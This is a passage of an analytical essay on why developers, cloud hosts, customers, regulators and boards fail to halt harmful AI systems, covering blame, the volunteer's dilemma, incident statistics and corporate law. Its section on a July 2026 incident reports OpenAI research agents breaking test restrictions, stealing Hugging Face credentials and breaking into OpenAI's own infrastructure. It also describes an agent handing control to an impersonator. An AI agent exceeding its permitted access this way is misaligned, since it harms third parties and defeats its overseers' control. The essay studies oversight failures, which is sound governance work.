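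Drug companies, investors and patients' families had drawn attention to the losses caused by refusal. Increasing F from 0.1 to 5 in the example raises the regulator's threshold from 1 to 33 percent. If people also mistake 80 percent of justified refusals for false alarms, the threshold rises to 45 percent.

Whether blame produces too few halts or too many depends mainly on which victims people can see and whether they can connect those victims to a decision. When a company withdraws a popular AI model, those who lose by it know at once whom to blame, while people the model might have harmed may never learn that they were in danger, so blame tends to produce too few halts. It could produce too many after an AI disaster with named victims and a clear cause. If M rose to 100 and people could trace every missed halt and recognise every justified one, the personal threshold would be about 1 percent,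 half of society's threshold in the running example.

Employers can change the balance without waiting for a disaster by reducing the blame for false alarms. Some factories do this for workers who stop a production line, and some airlines do it for pilots who break off a landing. Cutting F from 1 to 0.1 would lower the 83 percent threshold in the table to about 10 percent. Cutting F to 0.01 would lower the threshold to 1 percent, and the person would then halt too readily.

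## Divided responsibility: developers, cloud hosts, customers and regulators

Blame is easier to avoid when several organisations share a decision. An AI system in use usually depends on a developer that trained the model, a cloud company that runs the computers, and a business that built a product on the model. The product's users and at least one regulator also have some say. Each can stop part of the system but can reasonably think somebody else is better placed to decide.

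| Party | What it can stop | What it knows | Why it might leave the decision to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, wherever the developer runs it | The model's abilities and test results, but less about how each customer uses it | Customers chose the use, and regulators set the rules |
| Cloud host | The servers and accounts it rents out | How much computing a customer uses, but little about what the model is doing | The developer understands the model, and cutting off a large customer could breach a contract |
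| Business using the model | Its own product, and the tools and accounts it lets the model use | Failures in daily use, often before the developer hears of them | The developer tested the model, and other customers still use it |
| User | Their own session | What happened to them | One complaint seems unlikely to matter, and experts are presumably watching |
| Regulator | Sale or use of the system, where the law allows | Mostly what companies report | The company knows more, and another agency may have the power |

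Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to book hotels. The travel company runs the agent's program on one cloud host's servers, and the developer runs the model on another's. If the developer stops the model, bookings the program has already sent will still go through, and if the travel company shuts down its program, the model will keep serving its other customers. Perez identifies six places to interrupt such a system, from the model down to the power supply, but interrupting it at any of them does not undo a payment already made. Cutting the power may also destroy the records that investigators need.

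Some businesses can stop their own agents precisely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the software company Salesforce has developed a product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot stop the copies.

Customers often see harm first but cannot tell what caused it. An airline can use its own engineers and flight data to challenge an aircraft manufacturer, and independent investigators examine accidents. Perez argues that hospitals and banks have no such independence from AI developers, because they cannot inspect the models they use.

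The law mostly requires these parties to inform one another. The EU's AI Act requires a business to suspend its own use of a risky system and report it, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the whole system has stopped. California's law on frontier developers requires them to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but doesn't specify what the office should do with the reports. Such reports can be useful, but a company that has made one may feel it has done its part.

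European law can also move a duty away from the party best able to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's legal duties, even if the original developer still runs the model.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n parties know about a danger and any one of them can end it. Ending it is worth b to each party, whoever acts, but the party that acts loses c, which is less than b. Every party wants the danger to end but would prefer that another party act.

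If the parties are alike and cannot coordinate, each acts with some probability short of certainty. A party that acts gets b − c. A party that waits gets b, unless all the others wait too. If each party waits with probability q, the other n − 1 all wait with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so waiting is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium, acting and waiting are worth the same, which means that

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

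The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

In the running example, a halt costs the company $1 billion and a disaster would cost it $5 billion. If the danger has a 40 percent chance of being real, a halt spares the company an expected loss of $2 billion, so c/b is 0.5. Suppose other companies could also halt the system, at the same cost and with as much to lose.

| Companies able to halt the system | Chance that any one company halts it | Chance that nobody does |
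|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

A company on its own would certainly halt the system, but with four companies there is a 40 percent chance that none does and the danger continues. That chance approaches 50 percent as more companies join. With four companies, it would fall to about 5 percent if each company's loss from halting the system were only a tenth of its gain from ending the danger (c/b = 0.1).

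Real groups do better than the formula predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer.

The model also assumes that one party's action is enough. Stopping GPT-4 in 2023 would have required action by both OpenAI and Microsoft, as Second Thoughts pointed out. If a halt needed four companies and each independently had an 80 percent chance of acting, it would succeed 41 percent of the time. Dividing control can prevent a halt either because everyone waits for somebody else or because one reluctant company keeps its part running.

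### Bystanders and the stop button

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested how people behave when others could also help. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, because each student seemed to feel less responsible when others could act.

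In another of their experiments, smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people waiting alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. The actors' calm probably suggested that nothing was wrong. A cloud host that sees a developer carry on after a warning might draw the same conclusion.

A victim needs only one person to help. If each of five listeners had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, at least one would help 84 percent of the time, almost as often as a single listener did. So although the seizure experiment is good evidence that individuals hold back in groups, it does little to show that victims are less likely to get help when more people are present.

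Later research supports both points. *The Bystander-Effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and among people who knew one another. *Would I Be Helped?* (Richard Philpot and colleagues, 2020) studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were there. But a fight is easy to recognise, whereas early warnings about an AI system are usually ambiguous, like smoke in a waiting room.

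The incident at Davis station in February 2026 was therefore unusual. According to the Albany Advertiser, more than a dozen commuters walked past Steven McCluskey, and one man seemed to watch briefly before turning away. Perez adds that two people pulled at McCluskey and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

The volunteer's dilemma does not explain this well, because pressing a button takes almost no effort. Even if c/b had been 1 percent, the chance of none of twelve people acting would have been less than 1 percent. More likely, some commuters did not realise that he was dying, and those who tried to help did not think of the button.

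In July, after the publicity campaign, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. The person just ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury (WHDH, 2026). The campaign may have helped, but being so close may also have made it easier for that person to see what was wrong.

Making a stop button obvious also makes it easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

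### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

Perez used incident reports to find out how often anybody stops an AI system that is causing harm. In May 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez settled their disagreements using fixed rules and personal judgement, then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 for the analysis.

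Perez coded 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, as having no stop, counting only stops that interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but this didn't count as a stop because the harm was already over.

In the other 241 incidents, private organisations such as developers stopped the system 76 times, government agencies 58 times, courts 41 times, platforms or cloud providers 34 times, and automatic cut-offs 32 times.

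Perez also found that somebody could have stopped the system but did not in 340 of the 972 incidents in which it kept running. In the other 632, stopping it would have required legal authority or technology that nobody had at the time. When the successful stops are also counted, people used an available stop in about 41 percent of cases.

What was missing in the 632 incidents depended heavily on the type of harm.

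| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Authority was the missing element in 87 percent of these cases involving ordinary tools, but in only 14 percent of those involving agents. Overall, people stopped agents in 32 percent of incidents and ordinary tools in 18 percent. Perez leaves the reason open, but responsibility may have been clearer with agents. Two-thirds of the incidents with agents involved physical harm, and a driverless car usually has one operator and a licensing authority, whereas nobody in particular is in charge of a deepfake that has spread across several platforms.

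The 80 percent figure probably overstates how rarely people stop dangerous systems, because the database is likely to miss halts that prevented all harm. But it seems fairly reliable as a description of reported harms, since 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop. However, Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and corrected five.

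The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain. The coding rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in legal authority, and on that basis authority was missing in 80 percent of the 632 cases. Both models cited the deepfake rule in 249 of the cases. Counting all 249 as technical gaps instead would reduce the share to about 41 percent.

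Perez's coding cannot show why people left an available stop unused. They may not have noticed the harm, doubted that it was serious, feared losing money, or expected somebody else to act. The 340 cases are also an imprecise measure of reluctance, because a coder could reasonably call a stop either unused or missing if an operator could switch off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. The models' labels differed in this way for 273 incidents.

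Some cases classed as missing authority may therefore involve reluctance. Perez includes COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, among these cases. No institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it, despite evidence of racial bias, but a court that used it could have chosen to stop. Only interviews or internal records could show whether those involved were unwilling to act or lacked the power to do so.

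### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Some internal records that OpenAI released after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems show that its staff had noticed problems weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff traced it to agents in a test and decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen agents breaking the test's restrictions a month earlier.

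Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the theft of Hugging Face credentials. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but there was no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already discovered the theft and replaced two of the same credentials.

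OpenAI took another nine days to stop everything involved. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model at issue. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed.

As the victim, Hugging Face had a strong reason to act quickly, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two companies were in touch. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Only OpenAI could halt them at the source, and it did not yet know that they had attacked Hugging Face.

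The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse, because the on-call staff had a warning and a test they could stop. They may simply have misjudged the danger. Dividing the evidence between teams could have made that mistake more likely, because staff who did not know what their colleagues had seen in May would have thought the problem was new. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since told responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

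### Making one party responsible

In the volunteer's dilemma, uncertainty about who will act disappears if everyone knows whose job it is. The responsible party acts because nobody else will, and the others can safely wait. Giving the same power to many parties makes it less clear who should act. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives, so no single agency is clearly at fault if none requests one.

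The responsible party also needs the others to cooperate. When the Conficker worm began infecting computers in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation is harder to get against an AI system because, unlike the worm, it earns money for most of the companies that would have to stop it. Perez therefore proposes binding every company needed for a halt to a plan before the system goes into use.

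An agent also needs a way to verify who is entitled to stop it. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Identity checks would prevent this but could delay a legitimate halt.

A single responsible party may still fail to act, so it makes sense to name a second that must step in if the first hasn't acted within a fixed time. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of acting, the halt would happen 96 percent of the time. The second party would need its own access to the evidence, or it would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

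## Can directors be sued for halting a profitable AI product?

A board may accept that halting a model is its job and still worry that shareholders will sue over the lost profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe to shareholders. Shareholders can sue over a halt, but the suit would almost certainly fail if the directors had studied the evidence and had no personal stake in the outcome. Directors face more legal danger if they ignore signs that their product could kill people.

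### Why a lawsuit over a halt would probably fail

Directors have two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit and not their own.

Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. Unless shareholders can rebut that presumption, the court asks only whether the decision had a rational business purpose, not whether it was wise.

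In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the team was losing money but would not install lights for night games. The club's president allegedly believed that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. A board that withdraws an AI model because it might hurt people has a much better reason to give up revenue than the Cubs had.

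Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The state's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have adopted such a waiver, but it does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain.

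Since 2022, a charter has also been able to protect senior officers, but not against claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A chief executive who orders a halt alone may therefore have less protection than a board that votes for one.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from staff and outside experts. Before halting a model, a board should read the safety team's evidence, hear from people who disagree, and record its reasons. In an emergency, an afternoon could be enough for this, because courts consider how much time the directors had.

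### When directors have less protection

Directors of an ordinary company can lose in court if they openly put some other aim above the company's value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craigslist's founder and its chief executive, who together controlled the company, wanted to keep running the classified-advertising site as a community service that charged for very little. They adopted a takeover defence against eBay, which owned 28 percent. The court struck it down because directors of a for-profit corporation could not use such a defence to protect a strategy that openly rejected making money for shareholders.

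The court did not order Craigslist to raise its prices, but the case gives directors good reason to explain how a halt protects the company, for example by avoiding lawsuits or a government ban. They can usually do this easily, because a disaster would hurt the company too. If they wrote that the halt could only harm shareholders and that they did not care, shareholders could accuse them of bad faith, which a waiver does not cover.

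A conflict of interest also weakens the board's protection. If most directors owned large stakes in a rival that would gain customers during the halt, a court could make them prove the decision was fair. But conflicts at AI companies more often give directors a reason to keep the product running, because those who own shares lose money from a halt. Two directors whom OpenAI added in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring.

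Directors have the least freedom when they sell the company. Once they decide to sell control, *Revlon* (1986) requires them to seek the best price reasonably available. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. His claim is slightly too strong, because Delaware courts have let boards refuse bids they honestly considered too low. But Twitter's directors could hardly have used that defence if their own advisers valued the company at less than the offer.

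A halt could also let a buyer back out of a sale that the board has already agreed. In 2020, the seller of 15 luxury hotels closed two of them and cut services at others because of Covid. Delaware's courts let the buyer abandon the $5.8 billion deal because the seller had promised to run the hotels as usual until the sale was complete. The changes broke that promise even if they were a reasonable response to the pandemic. A developer that expects to be bought could reduce this risk by negotiating a clause that permits safety halts.

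### The danger of not looking

Directors can also be sued for failing to watch for danger. Under *Caremark* (1996), they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board. They may be liable if they never set one up, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Delaware's Supreme Court has since classed these failures as disloyalty, so a waiver does not protect directors from paying damages.

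Shareholders rarely win such cases, but two of the exceptions involved deadly products. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about safety problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

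The Boeing case more closely resembles a failure to halt a product. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash it accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe. In 2021 a Delaware court let a shareholder lawsuit against the directors proceed, treating the first crash as a warning that the board had ignored. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Blue Bell's directors also settled, so no trial determined whether either board had breached its duty.

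Safety is surely as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that receives no regular reports on dangerous behaviour by the company's models is taking an avoidable legal risk. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, which would make such a lack of reporting less likely.

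But these cases do not require a board to halt a model. If the directors hear the warnings, discuss them seriously and decide to carry on, the business judgment rule will usually protect them even if they turn out to be wrong. Courts are also more willing to hold directors liable for overlooking legal violations than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a lawsuit against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis.

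That distinction may help shareholders of AI developers more as safety laws accumulate. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could face penalties under California law if it broke its own Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. Directors who knew about such a violation and did nothing would be in a weaker position than directors who had only underestimated a danger.

People injured by an AI system cannot bring an oversight claim, because the claim belongs to the company, which receives any damages. Shareholders also cannot sue on the grounds that a disaster would damage their other investments. In 2024 a Delaware court rejected that argument against Meta's directors, holding that they owed duties to investors as shareholders of Meta, not as owners of the whole stock market.

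### What changes at a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

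Section 365 makes a halt easier to defend, because directors satisfy the duty to balance if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They can halt a model to protect people outside the company, which removes most of the problem in the eBay case. But the same test also protects directors who weigh the danger and leave the model running.

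Under section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue to enforce the balance. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent.

At the first day's closing price, a shareholder needed only about 20,600 Anthropic shares to reach the $2 million threshold for suing, whereas 2 percent of the company was worth about $32 billion. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2 percent, worth $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue, both for halting too readily and for neglecting its public benefit.

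Anthropic acknowledges that public benefit status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and created its trust partly for that reason. The law is also largely untested at this scale. Ortutay points out that the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

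OpenAI's directors are subject to a stricter rule than balancing on safety and security issues. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit kept control of the new public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change in return for a set of commitments. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's charter must require directors to consider "only the Mission" on these issues, which excludes shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

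If a halt is a safety decision, an OpenAI director who votes against it because of the lost revenue violates the company's charter. Shareholders would have little reason to complain, but two state attorneys general can act for the public. Delaware's represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and California's can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also directly require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California agreement also requires the committee to have an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

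These powers are better suited to blocking a model's release than to withdrawing one already in use. The committee can refuse to approve a release, but leaving a model running may not require anyone's approval. The committee's power to require safeguards might extend to withdrawing a released model, but neither agreement states this explicitly. OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, so the company could perhaps treat a disputed halt as an ordinary product decision.

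Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. This partly answers a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), who called the nonprofit's control "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dates of the two delays and the reasons for them are not public, so the delays may have been short or uncontroversial.

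Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee the company properly. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that they had their own staff. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the earlier incidents that led to the Hugging Face breach. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second such director within a year, but it had not done so by September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

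Most of the nonprofit's directors would therefore be overseeing themselves. They must take yearly training on their duties to each board. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, where Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, an expert described a nonprofit director's duties as care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. Training may remind directors of those duties, but the nonprofit would still lack an independent majority.

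### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on the power to choose directors. In its 2026 announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment, the company describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trust's five trustees generally elect a majority of the board, but Ortutay explains that they do not fully control that majority.

The trust elects three of the seven directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control to appoint or remove that person. If the trust's three directors wanted a halt and the three elected by the other shareholders did not, the seventh would decide. Gadinis also points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the company. If it disagreed with the board about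 a dangerous model, it would have to replace directors, and might not be able to replace enough of them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must consider in a safety decision | Only the mission | Shareholders' finances, people affected and the public benefit |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board | The trust and the founders, with one seat needing the agreement of both |
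| Who outside the company's board can block a release | The nonprofit's safety committee | Nobody, though the trust can try to replace directors |
| Who can go to court for the public | The attorneys general | Nobody, though large enough shareholders can enforce the balance |

On paper, OpenAI has the stronger arrangement for a halt. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but they have to work through directors.

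A large enough majority of investors could also end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. The paper, described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), was written before Anthropic published its prospectus. Fried considers the investors' power useful because it should stop the trustees from going too far, and he expects the trustees to "back off" if investors strongly object. That would protect shareholders from a reckless trust, but it could also discourage the trustees from defending an expensive halt.

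### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests with its public benefit. This is a weaker promise than OpenAI's rule, because balancing does not always mean putting safety first. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so the public cannot yet compare its disclosures with Anthropic's.

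Anthropic also warns that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a missed payment could put it in default on other agreements. A board planning a long halt would need to check that the company could keep making these payments.

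If the share price falls after a halt, investors cannot sue for securities fraud merely because the company stopped selling a product. They must show that the company made a false or misleading statement, such as an assurance that a model was safe when it already had serious doubts. A halt can expose such a statement, so a company that has exaggerated a model's safety has a reason not to halt it. Delaying the halt would probably make the eventual lawsuit worse for the company, since more people would buy shares without knowing the truth.

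People who bought shares in the public offering have a stronger claim if the prospectus was misleading, because they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Their damages cannot exceed the offering price minus the shares' later value. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, so the price would have to fall more than 14 percent from there before these buyers had a loss to claim. At $78, their combined claims could reach about $5.6 billion. The company would be liable, and its directors might be too, unless they had investigated carefully before approving the prospectus.

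Customers could sue over lost service as well, but the company would be the defendant, and standard contracts leave them little to claim.

### A month-long halt goes to court

Suppose a developer's main model earns $100 million a day. The company's safety team thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the model could cause a disaster, while outside evaluators put it at 2 percent. After two long meetings, the board withdraws the model for 30 days at a cost of $3 billion. Further tests find nothing wrong, the share price falls, and a pension fund sues the directors on the company's behalf.

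The fund has a reasonable financial argument. If a disaster would cost the company $5 billion, a 15 percent chance of avoiding it was worth only $750 million. The directors could reply that a disaster might have destroyed the company. If the company was worth $300 billion and had even a 2 percent chance of being destroyed, the halt was worth $6 billion to shareholders. A court would leave that disagreement to the board.

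The fund would probably lose before trial. It would have to ask the directors to sue themselves, or show that at least half of them could not consider the request fairly. Showing this is difficult if the directors have no conflict of interest and the charter protects them from damages for carelessness. An order to restore the model would not help much either, because the 30 days would be over before most courts reached a decision.

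A different set of facts could change the result.

| What changes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The board decides in ten minutes without reading anything | It may have breached the duty of care, but a waiver would spare the directors from paying damages |
| Most directors own large stakes in a rival | The case could go to trial, and the directors might have to prove that the halt was fair |
| Directors of an ordinary company write that the halt will harm shareholders and is purely for humanity's benefit | The fund could argue bad faith |
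| Directors of a public benefit corporation write the same thing | They would probably win if they had also considered shareholders' interests |
| OpenAI's directors write the same thing about a safety decision | They would be following their charter |
| The board never discusses the warning, and the model causes a disaster | Shareholders could bring an oversight claim, and a waiver would not help |

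### Lawsuits or losing office

Directors of public companies very rarely pay damages themselves, and insurance or the company usually covers them. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors, those who were not also company executives, had paid anything with their own money. A lawsuit can still take years and damage a director's reputation, so some directors may fear being sued more than the odds of having to pay justify.

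Losing office is a more realistic threat. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 left the board within days, without any court ruling against them. Fried and Reiter give another example, the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors had the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. The next year its parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the distributor permanent rights to the brand there. In both cases the directors used their authority and got the opposite of what they wanted. However, neither case involved halting a dangerous product, and Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians of a social mission power over investors.

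Ordinary shareholders cannot vote out the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic, so pressure on directors would have to come from elsewhere. At Anthropic, founders and employees have formal power over the trust. At OpenAI, directors depend on a nonprofit board made up mostly of the same people, but they still need the cooperation of executives, staff and investors. Kolter's committee delayed two models and Kolter kept the job, so people do not always lose their positions over a halt. Delaying a release is probably safer for directors than withdrawing a model that provides most of a company's income.

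Fear of losing their seats therefore deters directors more than fear of being sued, and better legal protection would do little to reduce it. Directors who say the law prevents them from halting a dangerous model are usually wrong, and at OpenAI the law favors halting it.

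## The November 2023 OpenAI crisis as a test of formal authority

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had more legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit than the directors of almost any other company. They used it to dismiss Altman as chief executive on 17 November, but he was back in the post five days later. A board that orders an AI system halted may have to replace a chief executive who refuses to carry out the order. The crisis is the best evidence of how hard that can be, although the dismissal itself did not halt any AI system.

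Much of that evidence comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial, which began in April 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had something to gain or lose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman but still held a stake in the company that he estimated at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted with him, later lost their board seats. Altman was defending his own position, because Musk wanted the court to remove him.

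### The board's powers on paper

In 2023 a nonprofit with no shareholders controlled all of OpenAI, including the subsidiaries that raised money and sold products. Its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, and normally only another director or a state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and investors had agreed to cap their own profits at up to 100 times their investment.

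Staff, who held stakes through a company called Aestas, had accepted similar terms. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the duty to OpenAI's mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The first page carried a warning that the company might never make a profit.

A majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the bylaws allowed removal in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. *Non-profit motives* (2023) describes the board as answerable only to itself. Three members were independent: Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. None owned equity in OpenAI, so they had no shares that could lose value if their decisions cost the company money.

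OpenAI also promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Not For Private Gain counts this promise among the safeguards of the old structure.

These powers had two practical weaknesses. The first was that the board relied on Altman for information. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she had joined a nonprofit built to resist investor pressure, but that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

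The board's power was also limited because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion, held a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, and had a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting the technology's commercial use. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI could barely function if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

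### The case against Altman

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, published online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board to Altman, chairman Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent members. Four of the six votes could now remove Altman, but that required Sutskever and all three independent members to agree.

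The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

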